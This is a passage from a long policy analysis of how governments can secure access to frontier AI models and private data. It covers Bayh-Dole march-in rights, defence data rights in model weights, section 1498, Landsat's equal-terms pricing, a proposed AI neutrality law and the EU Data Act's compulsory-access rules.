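Mandatory testing could also make developers less open. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, although European law lets the office demand access to some models. An engineer may be more willing to tell CAISI about a worrying result if CAISI cannot use it to block the product. Congress could partly preserve that trust by giving the power to block releases to an office that doesn't run the tests, but the evaluators would still have to pass on serious findings.

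A law would also have to settle who pays for the testing. Anthropic can afford to lend the government staff and computing power, but a smaller developer might not be able to. Evaluators who depend on such contributions may find it harder to recommend blocking a contributor's model.

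## Government licences to technology it helped pay for

When a government pays for research, it usually keeps some right to use the results. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act sets out these rights for patents on federally funded inventions, and defence contract rules do so for software and technical data. Under both, the government's rights depend on what it paid for. Private investors have paid for most frontier model development, so the government's existing rights cover little of what it wants.

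### Patents under the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, non-profits and small firms own the patents on inventions they make with federal money. Presidential policy later extended similar treatment to large companies. In return, the government receives a "nonexclusive, nontransferable, irrevocable, paid-up license", according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. "Paid-up" means the government owes no royalty. Suppose a university uses an Energy Department grant to invent a way of training models with half the usual computing power, then licenses the patent to a start-up. The department could use the method in its own laboratories, or have a contractor use it on the department's behalf, without paying the university or the start-up.

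The agency that funded the research can also "march in", which means requiring the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license somebody else on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* sets out four grounds:

- The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time.
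- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained the promise.

The owner has 60 days to appeal to the Court of Federal Claims. If the agency relied on the first or third ground, it must wait until all appeals have ended, by which time an AI technique could easily be out of date.

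### Drug prices and the unused power to march in

No agency has ever marched in. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to do so and turned them all down, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most petitioners wanted cheaper drugs or other medical products.

The argument over drug prices is about how to interpret the Act's definition of practical application, which requires an invention's benefits to be "available to the public on reasonable terms". The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* describes two readings. Campaigners argue that a very high price is an unreasonable term. Their opponents argue that Congress never meant the Act to control prices, and that putting the product on sale is enough to meet the definition. The National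 Institutes of Health has taken the second view when rejecting petitions about HIV drugs and other treatments.

The prostate cancer drug Xtandi shows how hard it is to persuade the government to march in because of a high price. Xtandi could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year, and three of its patents came from federally funded research at the University of California. The Department of Health and Human Services refused to march in, most recently in March 2023. It said the drug was widely available and, given the time left on the patents, the proceedings would take too long to be an effective way of lowering the price.

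NIST's draft guidance of December 2023 would have let agencies consider price. About 91% of the 51,762 comments that GAO counted supported the draft, but all 52 from universities opposed it. C-IP2's *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024) argues that the draft contradicted the text and purpose of the Bayh-Dole Act. Agencies could not agree on the draft, and by December 2025 NIST had no timetable for finishing it.

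Even a successful march-in might achieve little, because the agency can license only the patents it funded. One academic study cited by GAO found that 18 of the 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 were protected solely by federally funded patents. For the others, a competitor would still have needed permission to use a private patent, or there would have been no federally funded patent to license. An AI product that combines dozens of techniques would probably raise the same problem. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) nevertheless advises companies to check their federally funded AI patents in case NIST completes the guidance.

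The power can still be useful as a threat. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard in a letter that his department had begun a march-in process, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*. Higher Ed Dive reported that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Lutnick accused Harvard of failing to disclose inventions on time, to favour American industry and to put its inventions to use. Those are legitimate concerns under the Act, but the administration was also in several other disputes with Harvard, so it is hard to treat the letter as routine enforcement.

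### Defence rights in software and technical data

Contract rules separate from those for patents determine what the military may do with a contractor's software and technical documents. Since 1 February 2026, defence contracting officers have used DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, a class deviation that keeps the long-standing link between funding and rights. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley.

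| Who paid for development | Government's rights | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use, change or release the material for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Both | Government purpose rights | Use it freely inside government, and share it outside for government work only |
| The developer alone (software) | Restricted rights | Run a program on one computer at a time, with backups and some changes |
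| The developer alone (technical data) | Limited rights | Use it inside government, and share it outside only in cases such as emergency repairs |
| Usually the developer alone (software sold to the public) | Commercial licence | Whatever the seller's customary licence allows |

Government purpose rights normally last five years and then become unlimited rights. The period starts when the parties sign the contract, so a slow project uses up part of it before there is anything to share.

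The accounting rules treat research charged to a company's general overheads as privately funded, even if the company recovers some of those overheads through government contracts. Under a fixed-price contract, however, any money the developer has to spend beyond the agreed price does not count as private funding. If the Army pays a fixed $50 million for a new model and the developer has to spend $80 million to finish it, the extra $30 million is ignored. The Army would be treated as the only funder and would get unlimited rights.

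A right to use software also doesn't by itself give an agency a copy, so the contract has to list what the developer must deliver. An agency that pays to develop a model but asks only for access through an API could have broad rights in weights that it never receives.

The rules do not mention model weights, and it is unclear whether weights are software or technical data. The military defines a computer program as a set of instructions that can make a computer perform an operation. A developer could argue that weights qualify because they determine what the model does. But weights are a long list of numbers that a separate program reads, which makes them look more like a database. DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), the older standard clause, excludes databases from software.

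### One model with three kinds of funding

Suppose a developer trains a model for $500 million and the Army wants to use it. The table shows how the Army's position under the standard rules would depend on where the money came from.

| Version | Fairly clear | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for everything | The Army gets a commercial licence if the model is on public sale | Whether restricted or limited rights apply to weights not sold commercially |
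| The Army then pays $5 million for fine-tuning | The Army gets unlimited rights in an adapter that it alone paid for | Its rights in the whole model after full fine-tuning |
| The Army pays $50 million of the original $500 million | The Army gets government purpose rights in any jointly funded software | Whether the developer can separate a privately funded part |

In the first version, the Army has no more right to the weights than any other customer. Whether weights count as software or technical data matters only if the developer delivers a model that it does not sell commercially. If they count as software, restricted rights would let the Army run them on only one computer at a time unless the contract allowed more, which is almost useless for a frontier model that may need many processors at once. If they count as technical data, limited rights would let the Army use them throughout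 the government.

In the second version, the Army's rights depend on the method of fine-tuning. Officials must trace the money to the smallest part of the software that they can practicably separate. The Army would get unlimited rights in a separate adapter, while the base model stayed private. After full fine-tuning, the Army could argue that the whole model is a single product with mixed funding, which would give the Army government purpose rights in all of it. The developer could reply that subtracting the old weights from the new ones isolates exactly what the Army paid for. The developer has the better argument, because the base model already worked before the Army spent anything. But the Army could not use either an adapter or a file of weight differences without the base model.

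The third version gives the Army much more. The rules set no minimum share for mixed funding, so the Army could get government purpose rights in all the weights by paying 10% of the cost. It could then give a copy to one of the developer's competitors and ask it to build a military planning tool. The competitor could not sell the model to banks at first, but the Army could allow that five years after signing. A careful developer would therefore use the Army's $50 million for something separate, such as a set of military tests, and pay for the training with its own money.

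The Army's claim to the training data is weaker in all three versions. It would keep its rights in any records it supplied and get unlimited rights in corrections to its own technical data. It could also argue for access to the developer's data, because the definition of software includes "related material" needed to recreate the software. The developer would answer that a collection of training text is a database, which the definition excludes. Contracts should settle this in advance, especially since much of the text may belong to other people.

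The government's rights in a model's outputs depend more on the work that produced them than on who funded the model. If an Army contract requires the developer to produce a study of fuel supplies, the Army gets unlimited rights in the study even if the developer wrote it with a privately funded model. If an Army officer asks a commercial chatbot about fuel supplies, the vendor's terms apply, along with GSA's ownership clause if the contract for the chatbot contains it.

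The Army might have no rights in successor models. Under the 2025 clause, the government keeps its rights in the "unchanged portions" of software that a contractor reuses in a derivative product. If the developer trained a new model on the jointly funded model's answers, no portion of the old weights would remain. The revoked order on federal land was meant to cover such models through its claim to "critical resources derivative" of those trained there.

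### Negotiating a different result

The parties can agree on a special licence. For instance, the Army could give up its right to share the weights with competitors in return for ten years of guaranteed use. The Army may not accept less than restricted rights in software or limited rights in data, and the developer does not have to offer more than the standard rights. The rules also generally forbid the department from requiring bidders to give up rights in privately developed software to win a contract.

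Both sides have more freedom under an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress lets the Defense Department use for research and prototypes without following most procurement rules. The standard Bayh-Dole and data-rights terms do not automatically apply. In the third version of the example, the same $50 million could buy a full copy of the weights or only discounted use. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an other transaction agreement.

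Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They generally found the Defense Department an attractive customer but disliked its contracting process, and preferred agreements that were quick, flexible and open to negotiation. Bowne recommends wider use of other transactions. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic showed that flexibility also has risks for suppliers, because a developer that negotiates outside the standard rules cannot count on their protection against demands for rights to technology it funded privately.

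### Patent licences that need no public funding

The government can use a patented invention without permission, even if it did not pay for the research. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, usually known as section 1498, the owner's remedy is to sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation"; the owner cannot get an injunction to stop the use. Congress extended this protection to contractors in 1918, and the Supreme Court later said the aim was to relieve them "entirely from liability of every kind" (quoted in KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*).

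If a developer has patented a way to run models on half as many chips, the Air Force could have a rival company use the method in a military system. The developer could then claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge would probably start from what a willing licensee would have paid. This arrangement avoids the main weakness of the access clause in the 2025 order, because a disagreement over price does not delay the government's use, but the government does not know the price in advance.

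Agencies have used section 1498 many times but have been cautious in prominent cases. According to KEI, an advocacy group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, officials considered using it for the antibiotic Cipro in 2001 and the flu drug Tamiflu in 2005 but used it for neither.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a compulsory licence that private companies could use too. A company working in nuclear energy could ask the Atomic Energy Commission for a licence to someone else's patent. The Commission could grant it only if, after a hearing, it found that the invention was of primary importance to nuclear energy, that the licence was of primary importance to the applicant's work, that this work was of primary importance to the Act's purposes, and that the applicant could not get reasonable terms from the owner.

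The U.S. Code required the terms to be equitable and "generally not less fair" than those given to similar licensees for comparable use. The owner received a reasonable royalty, which the Commission set if the two sides could not agree. The 2025 order also had a rule about comparable customers, but no official who could settle the price.

This part of the Act covers only patents whose owners applied before 1 September 1979, a deadline Congress extended four times and then let pass. Almost all of those patents have expired. The provision could serve as a model for a law on AI patents, but it gives the government no power over AI today.

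### What a patent licence leaves out

A patent licence gives permission to use an invention, but it does not oblige the owner to hand anything over. A drug company can often make a competitor's pill once it has permission, because the patent and the scientific literature describe the molecule. But a patent on a training method does not contain the weights the method produced, so a federal laboratory with a licence would still have to collect the training data, hire engineers and pay for the computing. It might spend hundreds of millions of dollars and end up with a worse model.

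Developers can also keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. One researcher cited by GAO estimates that only half of firms doing research patent their innovations, and that some deliberately leave their most important ones unpatented because patents expire. Secrecy suits AI developers particularly well because customers can use a model through an API without seeing how it works.

Section 1498 also covers copyright, but this would not help the government much. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, and a right to copy them is no use to an agency that has no copy. The government would need a law authorising it to seize secret weights. It would probably also owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

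An agency that has the weights still needs enough suitable chips to run the model and engineers to keep it working. For most agencies, a contract that guarantees service would be more useful than a licence.

### Whether public support justifies a claim on frontier models

Lutnick made the broadest recent case for a public return when he told Axios in September 2025 that taxpayers should get half the profits from university patents that result from federal funding. He compared the grants to fully funding a private business. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that NIST soon issued a funding notice that might require recipients to share revenue with the Commerce Department. The same reasoning could support a claim to AI models, with the government receiving access instead of money.

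The strength of the government's claim to a licence depends on how directly public money contributed to the model. If an agency paid for a training run, it has a good claim to use the resulting model. Decades of public research on neural networks also helped frontier developers, but researchers published most of that work for anyone to use. A claim based on that research would also apply to nearly every other technology company.

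Federal land falls between these cases. A developer that pays full market rent has already paid for the site, though priority for permits may also be worth a great deal. The standard rules would give the government nothing in return, because a lease or a faster permit is not a development cost charged to a government contract. The government therefore has to write any claim into the lease, as the 2025 order tried to do.

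Opponents reply that broad claims keep companies away from public work. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act, says Congress dropped an early profit-sharing proposal after agencies concluded that it would discourage companies from licensing inventions. Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, calls running public research like a government venture fund "a profoundly bad idea". Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that the government already collects 20 times more in taxes from university research parks than it would get from half of universities' royalties.

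Some critics think the existing system already puts too much weight on ownership. Zhang cites a 2018 article arguing that exclusive licences under Bayh-Dole keep other scientists from using basic discoveries. On that view, the public would gain more if universities made their discoveries freely available than if the government took a share of the income.

There is little evidence that march-in would deter companies, since GAO points out that nobody can measure the effects of a power that no agency has used. But frontier developers are unusually able to refuse federal funding. Unlike a university laboratory, which may depend on federal grants, a company that can raise $500 million privately does not need the Army's $50 million if it has to give its weights to a competitor in return.

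Companies have been more willing to grant broad permission to use their models. OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to wide military use in 2026 while keeping ownership of their technology. A government that helps pay for a model could therefore leave the weights with the developer and ask for several years of guaranteed access, at a discount that reflects its share of the cost. The government would still depend on the developer, but it would be much more likely to find a company willing to sign.

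## Equal-terms rules: satellite imagery and a proposal for AI models

A government that gets no special deal from a developer could still benefit from a rule that requires equal terms for every customer. The United States has tried such a rule for satellite images, and Ramzanali and Rajan proposed one for AI models in January 2026. The satellite rule did not limit the price, and many universities and poorer countries struggled to afford the images.

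### Landsat's commercial prices

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972 to photograph the Earth's land surface. At first, users paid roughly what it cost to copy an image. In the 1970s, a photograph cost between $8 and $50 and a digital tape cost $200, according to *The Availability of Landsat Data* (Draeger, Holm and colleagues, 1997), a history by US Geological Survey (USGS) staff.

In July 1984 the U.S. Congress passed the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act*, which directed the Commerce Department to hire a company to sell satellite images. The company could set its own prices but had to sell to everyone on a "nondiscriminatory basis". It had to publish its offers in advance and could not sell any image exclusively. Volume discounts could not exceed what the company saved by selling in bulk. The rule covered only "unenhanced data", meaning images with no more than basic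 corrections, so a firm that used the images to make crop forecasts could sell the forecasts to whomever it liked.

The government began raising prices in 1982 to prepare for handing over Landsat, and by 1985 it charged $4,400 for a digital image from the newest sensor. EOSAT, a joint venture of RCA and Hughes Aircraft, took over that year. It cut the price to $3,300 but had returned to $4,400 by 1992. The older sensor's prices are a better measure of the increase from the original $200, because the new sensor recorded much finer detail. Tapes from the older sensor rose from $200 in 1980 to $1,000 in 1990.

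The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, concluded that the 1984 rule had "essentially mandated a single price" for all customers. According to OTA's *Remotely Sensed Data From Space* (1992), EOSAT partly worked around the single price by offering researchers about $1 million in grants to buy images and selling academics a small selection for a nominal fee.

Sales never came close to paying for the satellites. In 1980 officials predicted that higher prices would bring in $30 million to $40 million a year, but the highest reported American sales were $14.6 million, in 1991. Landsat 6 alone cost the government about $220 million. EOSAT would have had to sell 50,000 images at $4,400 each to recover that sum, before paying any of its own costs.

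### The effects of price and technology

The figures that Draeger and colleagues give for American sales show that price was only part of the story.

| Year | Photographic images sold | Average price | Digital tapes sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 134,482 | $15 | 2,982 | $200 |
| 1982 | 115,025 | $20 | 4,974 | $250 |
| 1985 | 39,079 | $60 | 6,704 | $500 |
| 1989 | 3,623 | $150 | 9,103 | $1,000 |

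Sales of photographs fell by 97% while their price rose tenfold. But sales of tapes tripled while their price rose fivefold, so many users were evidently switching to computers. Shipments of photographs from the national archive had already fallen before the price increases, from almost 300,000 in 1976 to about 125,000 in 1980. EOSAT blamed some of its losses on competition from subsidised foreign satellites, such as France's SPOT.

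The effect of price is clearer among buyers with little money. In 1976 universities bought more than 25,000 photographs and 270 tapes for $177,000. In 1988 they paid $330,000 for about 400 photographs and 380 tapes. Officials from Indonesia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka complained about costs at a United Nations meeting that year. These countries had the same right to buy images as an oil company, but they could not afford the prices.

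Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, tried to isolate the effect of access on research by studying about 24,000 publications that used Landsat, from before and after the government relaxed the terms in 1995. Cloud and technical faults had left some areas with far fewer good images than others, so cheaper access should have helped research on the well-photographed areas more. In those areas, the chance that anyone published a study in a given year rose by about half relative to the rest. Landsat research also grew faster than other Earth science, so the spread of the web is unlikely to explain the growth. Researchers at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries gained most.

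The study cannot separate the effect of the lower price from that of another change made at the same time, which let scientists share images they had bought. It also uses a single price of $2,500 for the period after 1995, while Draeger and colleagues describe two prices. Federal agencies and affiliated researchers usually paid $425, while the general public still paid EOSAT $4,400 for images less than ten years old. If that account is right, research recovered partly because the government had stopped charging everyone the same price.

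Congress had by then abandoned the experiment. It declared in the *Land Remote Sensing Act* (1992) that full commercialisation "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future", and it returned Landsat to public management. The law kept equal terms by requiring one price for all users of data from the next government satellite, Landsat 7. That price could be no higher than the cost of filling an order, so taxpayers paid for the satellite itself.

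In 2008 the government dropped the charge altogether. Users had bought at most about 25,000 images a year, according to USGS, but they downloaded a million in the ten months after free downloads began that October. By March 2020 they had downloaded 100 million.

Better technology also helped increase downloads. USGS reports that moving to electronic delivery cut the cost of distributing an image "from dollars to pennies", so collecting a fee would now cost more than sending the image. Faster computers later let scientists analyse thousands of images at once. Gradual improvements in computing can't explain the abrupt increase in the first year, but they contributed greatly to the later growth. Free downloads also include many images that nobody would have paid for.

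The old fees had raised little new money for the government, because most buyers were federal agencies or were spending federal funds. A similar argument applies when one agency charges another for AI, as GSA does through USAi, but not when the money goes to private developers. AI is also harder to give away than images, because every answer uses computing power, while copying an image costs almost nothing.

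### Private satellites and government buyers

The 1984 Act also required operators of privately owned American satellites to sell images on equal terms. Companies objected that they could not charge more for faster or exclusive access, which might be their only advantage over a subsidised competitor. In 1992 the U.S. Congress removed the general requirement for private satellites. The Commerce Department can still impose it on particular images if the government paid for a substantial part of the satellite, or if wider access would serve the national interest.

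Private companies kept a narrower duty to governments. An American operator must offer any country's government the unenhanced images it has taken of that country's territory, as soon as they are available and on "reasonable terms and conditions". If a company photographs a flood in Kenya, the Kenyan government can buy the images even if the company would prefer to sell them only to an insurer. The law does not define a reasonable price or require the company to photograph the flood. An AI model has no equivalent of a country's territory, so a government would need another basis for a similar right.

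For national security reasons, the United States can also restrict what licensed companies collect or sell, according to the website PolicyRisk. A 1996 law, for example, bars them from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources.

The government has sometimes restricted access to satellite images by buying them rather than by issuing an order. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the military's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to one company's images of the country for about $1.9 million a month, which kept them from the press and other governments. The 1984 ban on exclusive sales would probably have prevented the deal, so the end of the equal-terms rule gave the government a new way to control information.

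Intelligence agencies now buy images in bulk. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, signed contracts of up to ten years with the companies BlackSky, Maxar and Planet. Maxar's could be worth $3.24 billion. The usual licence for such purchases lets the government share images with other American agencies, and with allies and relief organisations working with it.

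An ally that relies on images shared by another government depends on that government as well as on the seller. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to images that the US government had bought from Maxar. Ukraine had made no purchase of its own in that programme that would have protected its access.

Other agencies buy on a smaller scale. From 2023 to 2025, the Space Force paid private companies almost $124 million for space data and related services (Albon 2026, *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data*). The military's purchases have included pictures of suspected drug traffickers' airstrips and of a Chinese naval fleet (Novelly 2026, *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips*).

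NASA announced in June 2026 that it would buy satellite data from eight new companies and new products from six existing suppliers (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Awards Contract for Commercial Satellite Data Acquisition*). In October it gave EarthDaily just over $4 million to test whether its images can meet Landsat's standards (Boucher, 2026, *EarthDaily wins $4.3M NASA task order to test its data against Landsat*). A government with several suppliers has less need for a legal right to buy from any one of them.

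### The AI neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan are concerned about companies that build products on other companies' AI models. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on model APIs, and all three also sell applications that compete with their customers'. Anthropic already had a rival product, Claude Code, when it cut off the coding company Windsurf. Anthropic said it was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships".

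The proposed law would apply to anyone who offers a "foundation model", the paper's term for a model trained on broad data that customers can adapt to many tasks. It would also apply to whoever owns or controls the provider. The paper focuses on closed models, but the law would also cover open-weight models if their licences let the developer discriminate. A developer that kept a model entirely for itself would have no duty to release it.

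The draft sets no minimum size, unlike an earlier bill on large technology platforms that would have required regulators to designate each platform first. Congress would need to narrow the draft's definition of a foundation model, which is much broader than the one in the paper's main text. The definition covers any component that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, so read literally, it could include a spam filter.

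The central rule, which the authors adapted from American telephone law, prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. It covers prices, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new versions. A provider would also have to publish its prices, its service policies and its reasons for denying service. The draft specifically forbids providers to:

- bundle a model with a product that is not needed to supply it
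- favour companies in which they have a financial interest when computing power is scarce
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with it
- make access depend on a customer's accepting one of these practices.

A developer could still legally charge different prices for different levels of service, such as more for fast answers than for slow ones, provided that similar customers could choose either on the same terms. It could also turn away foreign adversaries and companies on certain government security lists, comply with court orders, and block fraud or cyberattacks.

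Enforcement is the least finished part of the proposal. It suggests the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission or a new digital regulator as the enforcer, and raises the possibility of letting state attorneys general and private companies sue. It includes no penalties. The 1984 satellite law was much more specific. It let the Commerce Department inspect a private operator's records, fine the operator up to $10,000 a day and suspend its licence.

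The paper also considers three ways to achieve neutrality without a new law. The FTC could write a rule under its existing powers, but companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. Judges could order neutrality in antitrust cases, but only one developer at a time. Developers could promise it themselves, but they have little reason to do so, and outsiders would struggle to detect violations.

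### Lessons from satellites for the AI proposal

Landsat shows that a rule of equal terms can leave poor buyers without access. The AI draft could do the same, because it would make developers publish their prices but would not cap them. Ramzanali and Rajan could reply that cheaper levels of service would help customers with little money. A university, for example, could pay less for answers delivered overnight, while a bank paid more for immediate ones.

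That answer works less well when both need the same service. In the 1992 debate over Landsat, some people wanted lower prices for public and academic users than for companies. One federal manager told OTA's workshop that this would be "an administrative nightmare", since university researchers often also work as consultants. A businessman replied that firms charge different prices all the time. The AI draft does not specify whether a university and a bank are similarly situated, so a developer could not be sure that an academic discount was legal. An explicit exception for research and education would solve most of this problem.

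AI buyers with little money have more alternatives than Landsat's customers had in 1985. Several developers compete on price, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model.

Equal-terms rules can also conflict with security. The satellite law let the Defense Department set conditions and allowed the government to repay operators for required technical changes, but not for lost profits. The AI draft lets developers act against malicious use, which would probably justify keeping a powerful hacking model from the general public. It is less clear whether a developer could give the model to one security company and refuse an equally trustworthy rival, as can happen when developers and officials choose who receives a model first.

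The draft protects a developer that refuses a customer in order to comply with a law, regulation or court order, but an informal request from the White House is none of these. If officials wanted OpenAI to exclude a particular company, OpenAI might need either a formal order or a security reason of its own. This would be slower for officials, but it would give the excluded company something to challenge.

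Equal-terms rules are hardest to apply to suppliers that use their own product. The 1984 law made the Landsat contractor pay the government full price for any images it used itself. Participants in OTA's workshop still feared that the contractor, EOSAT, could learn from customers' orders which products were in demand and then sell those products itself. EOSAT chose not to do so, but AI developers have long sold applications built on their own models, and these provide much of their income.

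The draft responds by banning the use of customers' confidential information and by extending the duty to services the developer owns. A regulator could fairly easily measure whether Claude Code gets faster answers than a rival coding tool or receives new models earlier. Equal prices would protect rivals less, because a payment from one part of Anthropic to another does not change the company's total profit. Requiring developers to run their applications as separate companies would be more effective but far more disruptive. The ban on bundles could be disruptive too, because it might prevent a developer from selling a chatbot and a coding tool in one subscription.

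Developers could also point out that Congress exempted private satellites from the equal-terms rule in 1992 to encourage investment. Private imaging grew afterwards, but large government contracts also helped, so the growth does not prove that the rule had been holding it back. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that competition alone will not protect AI customers, because a developer that leads for only a few months after each release can still use that time to damage a company that depends on it. Their argument is strongest for start-ups that have built their product around one model, and weaker for customers that can switch quickly.

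### What a government would gain

Equal terms would not give a government a discount, and it might lose the discounts it already has. OpenAI charges agencies half the list price for usage. A bank that buys the same amount could complain that it is similarly situated and deserves the same price. OpenAI might answer that public agencies are different, or it might end the discount to avoid the argument. The $1 offers of 2025 would have been even harder to defend.

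An agency would not get priority either. If a developer ran short of computing power, a disaster-relief agency would have to wait like any comparable customer unless it had paid for a faster service that others could also buy. Under the draft, a rated order would still put the agency first, because the law would require the developer to comply.

The rule would not give an agency broader permitted uses, because a developer that bans mass surveillance for every customer treats them all alike. The Pentagon could not have used the rule to remove Anthropic's two exceptions, since the Pentagon's terms were already looser than those of commercial customers.

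The proposed law would protect an agency from being singled out. Suppose a state sues a developer over the safety of its chatbot, and the developer responds by cancelling the state health department's account. The developer would need a reason for the cancellation that it also applied to similar customers. The same rule would apply if it instead gave the department slower service or held back new versions. A foreign ministry could also benefit, unless American sanctions or export controls applied to it.

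The draft's wording leaves some doubt about whether it protects federal agencies. The main prohibition protects "customers", which plainly could include them. But the draft also bans undue preferences for any "person", a term it defines by reference to antitrust law. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the United States was not a "person" entitled to sue for damages under a similar definition. Congress could remove the doubt by naming public agencies in the text.

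The protection's usefulness would depend on how quickly it could be enforced. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, while a discrimination case could take years. An agency that uses a model to process benefit claims would need a regulator able to order the developer to continue the service while the case was pending.

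## European rules on compulsory access to private data and models

Two European Union laws let public authorities demand access to technology companies' data or models, but neither requires a developer to keep serving an agency. The Data Act lets public bodies require companies to hand over existing data, and the AI Act lets the European Commission inspect models. A law the Commission proposed in June 2026 would change how public bodies buy cloud services and AI.

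### Who may demand data, and when

Chapter V of the EU Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), has applied since September 2025. National, regional and local authorities can use it, as can the European Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies. They cannot use it to investigate crimes or to administer customs and taxes, and the Act leaves defence and national security to the member states. The chapter therefore does not cover the military uses at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

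A public body must show an "exceptional need". In a public emergency, such as a flood, an epidemic or a major cyberattack, it must need the data to respond and be unable to get it in time by other means on equivalent conditions. An authority must also have officially declared or determined the emergency.

The test is stricter outside emergencies. The public body may ask only for non-personal data, and only if it cannot otherwise carry out a specific task that the law gives it, such as producing official statistics. It must first have tried every other way of getting the data, including offering to buy it at market rates. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff, are exempt from these requests.

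A regional government that wants a phone company's records of how people moved during a flood must specify the records, explain how it will use them, name the other organisations that will receive them and justify its choice of company. If anonymous records are not enough, it can ask for personal ones with the names replaced by codes. The request is normally published online.

The government may then use the records only in ways compatible with its stated purpose, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. It can share them with non-profit researchers, who may keep them for up to six months longer, but it cannot release them as open data. It also may not use them to develop a connected product, such as a smart meter, or a related service that competes with the company's own. It is unclear whether that ban covers a competing AI model, but the compatible-use rule would usually stop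 an authority from training one on flood records.

### Refusal and enforcement

A company has five working days to refuse an emergency request or ask for changes, and 30 working days for any other request. It can refuse if it does not control the data, if another public body has already requested similar data for the same purpose and has not reported deleting it, or if the request does not meet the Act's conditions.

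A company can't refuse simply because the data is a trade secret. It has to identify the secret parts, and the public body may demand them only as far as its purpose strictly requires. The public body must put safeguards in place before it receives them, and the company could validly refuse a request that doesn't commit to doing so.

Unresolved disputes go to the competent authority in the country where the company is established. A public body from another member state must submit its request through that authority from the start. If Spain's health ministry wanted data from a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin, Irish officials would examine the request first and could reject it. A company that offers services in the EU without a base there must appoint a legal representative, so having no office there would not exempt an American developer from the Act.

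Each member state sets its own penalties. Where personal data is involved, data-protection authorities can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties may deter companies from ignoring requests, but they are less useful in an emergency, when a dispute lasting a few weeks could make the data worthless.

### Costs plus a margin

Under the Act, the price depends mainly on the reason for the request. Suppose a navigation company owns traffic data that would sell for €2 million, preparing it for a public body costs €50,000, and the two sides accept a 10% margin.

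| Situation (hypothetical case) | The company receives |
|---|---|
| Emergency response, medium or large company | Nothing, so it bears the €50,000 itself |
| Emergency response, small company | €55,000, if it claims compensation |
| Another exceptional need | €55,000 |
| Official statistics, where national law forbids buying the data | Nothing |
| Voluntary sale | €2 million |

The €55,000 is less than 3% of the market value because it pays for the work of supplying the data, not the data itself. The Act does not define a reasonable margin. A public body that thinks the bill is too high can ask to see how the company calculated it and complain to the competent authority.

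The European Union set a more generous rule for companies that must share data with other businesses. They must offer "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but their compensation can reflect what they invested in collecting and producing the data. If the navigation company had spent €1 million on roadside sensors, it could try to recover part of that sum from another business but not from a public body using Chapter V.

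The duty to try the market first gives the company a strong reason to sell. If it turns down a genuine offer of €2 million, it may end up with €55,000. But the public body has an incentive to make a low offer, because a rejection might let it obtain the data much more cheaply through a compulsory request. The Act doesn't define the market rate, so the competent authority may have to decide whether an offer was high enough. That would be especially difficult for data that nobody has sold before, as it is for an unreleased model.

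### The proposal to limit requests to emergencies

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law that would narrow Chapter V from exceptional needs to public emergencies. Public bodies could still request data to respond to an emergency, reduce its effects or support the recovery. A statistics office could no longer use the chapter to get supermarkets' sales records for its ordinary inflation figures.

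According to the European Commission's *Digital package*, the proposal aims to give governments enough data in a flood or pandemic without placing extra burdens on companies. Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* argues that the change would make compulsory sharing a "last resort", but public bodies must already exhaust every alternative before making a request outside an emergency. The proposal would remove most of their power to make such requests, and with it many of the cases in which companies can now claim their costs and a margin.

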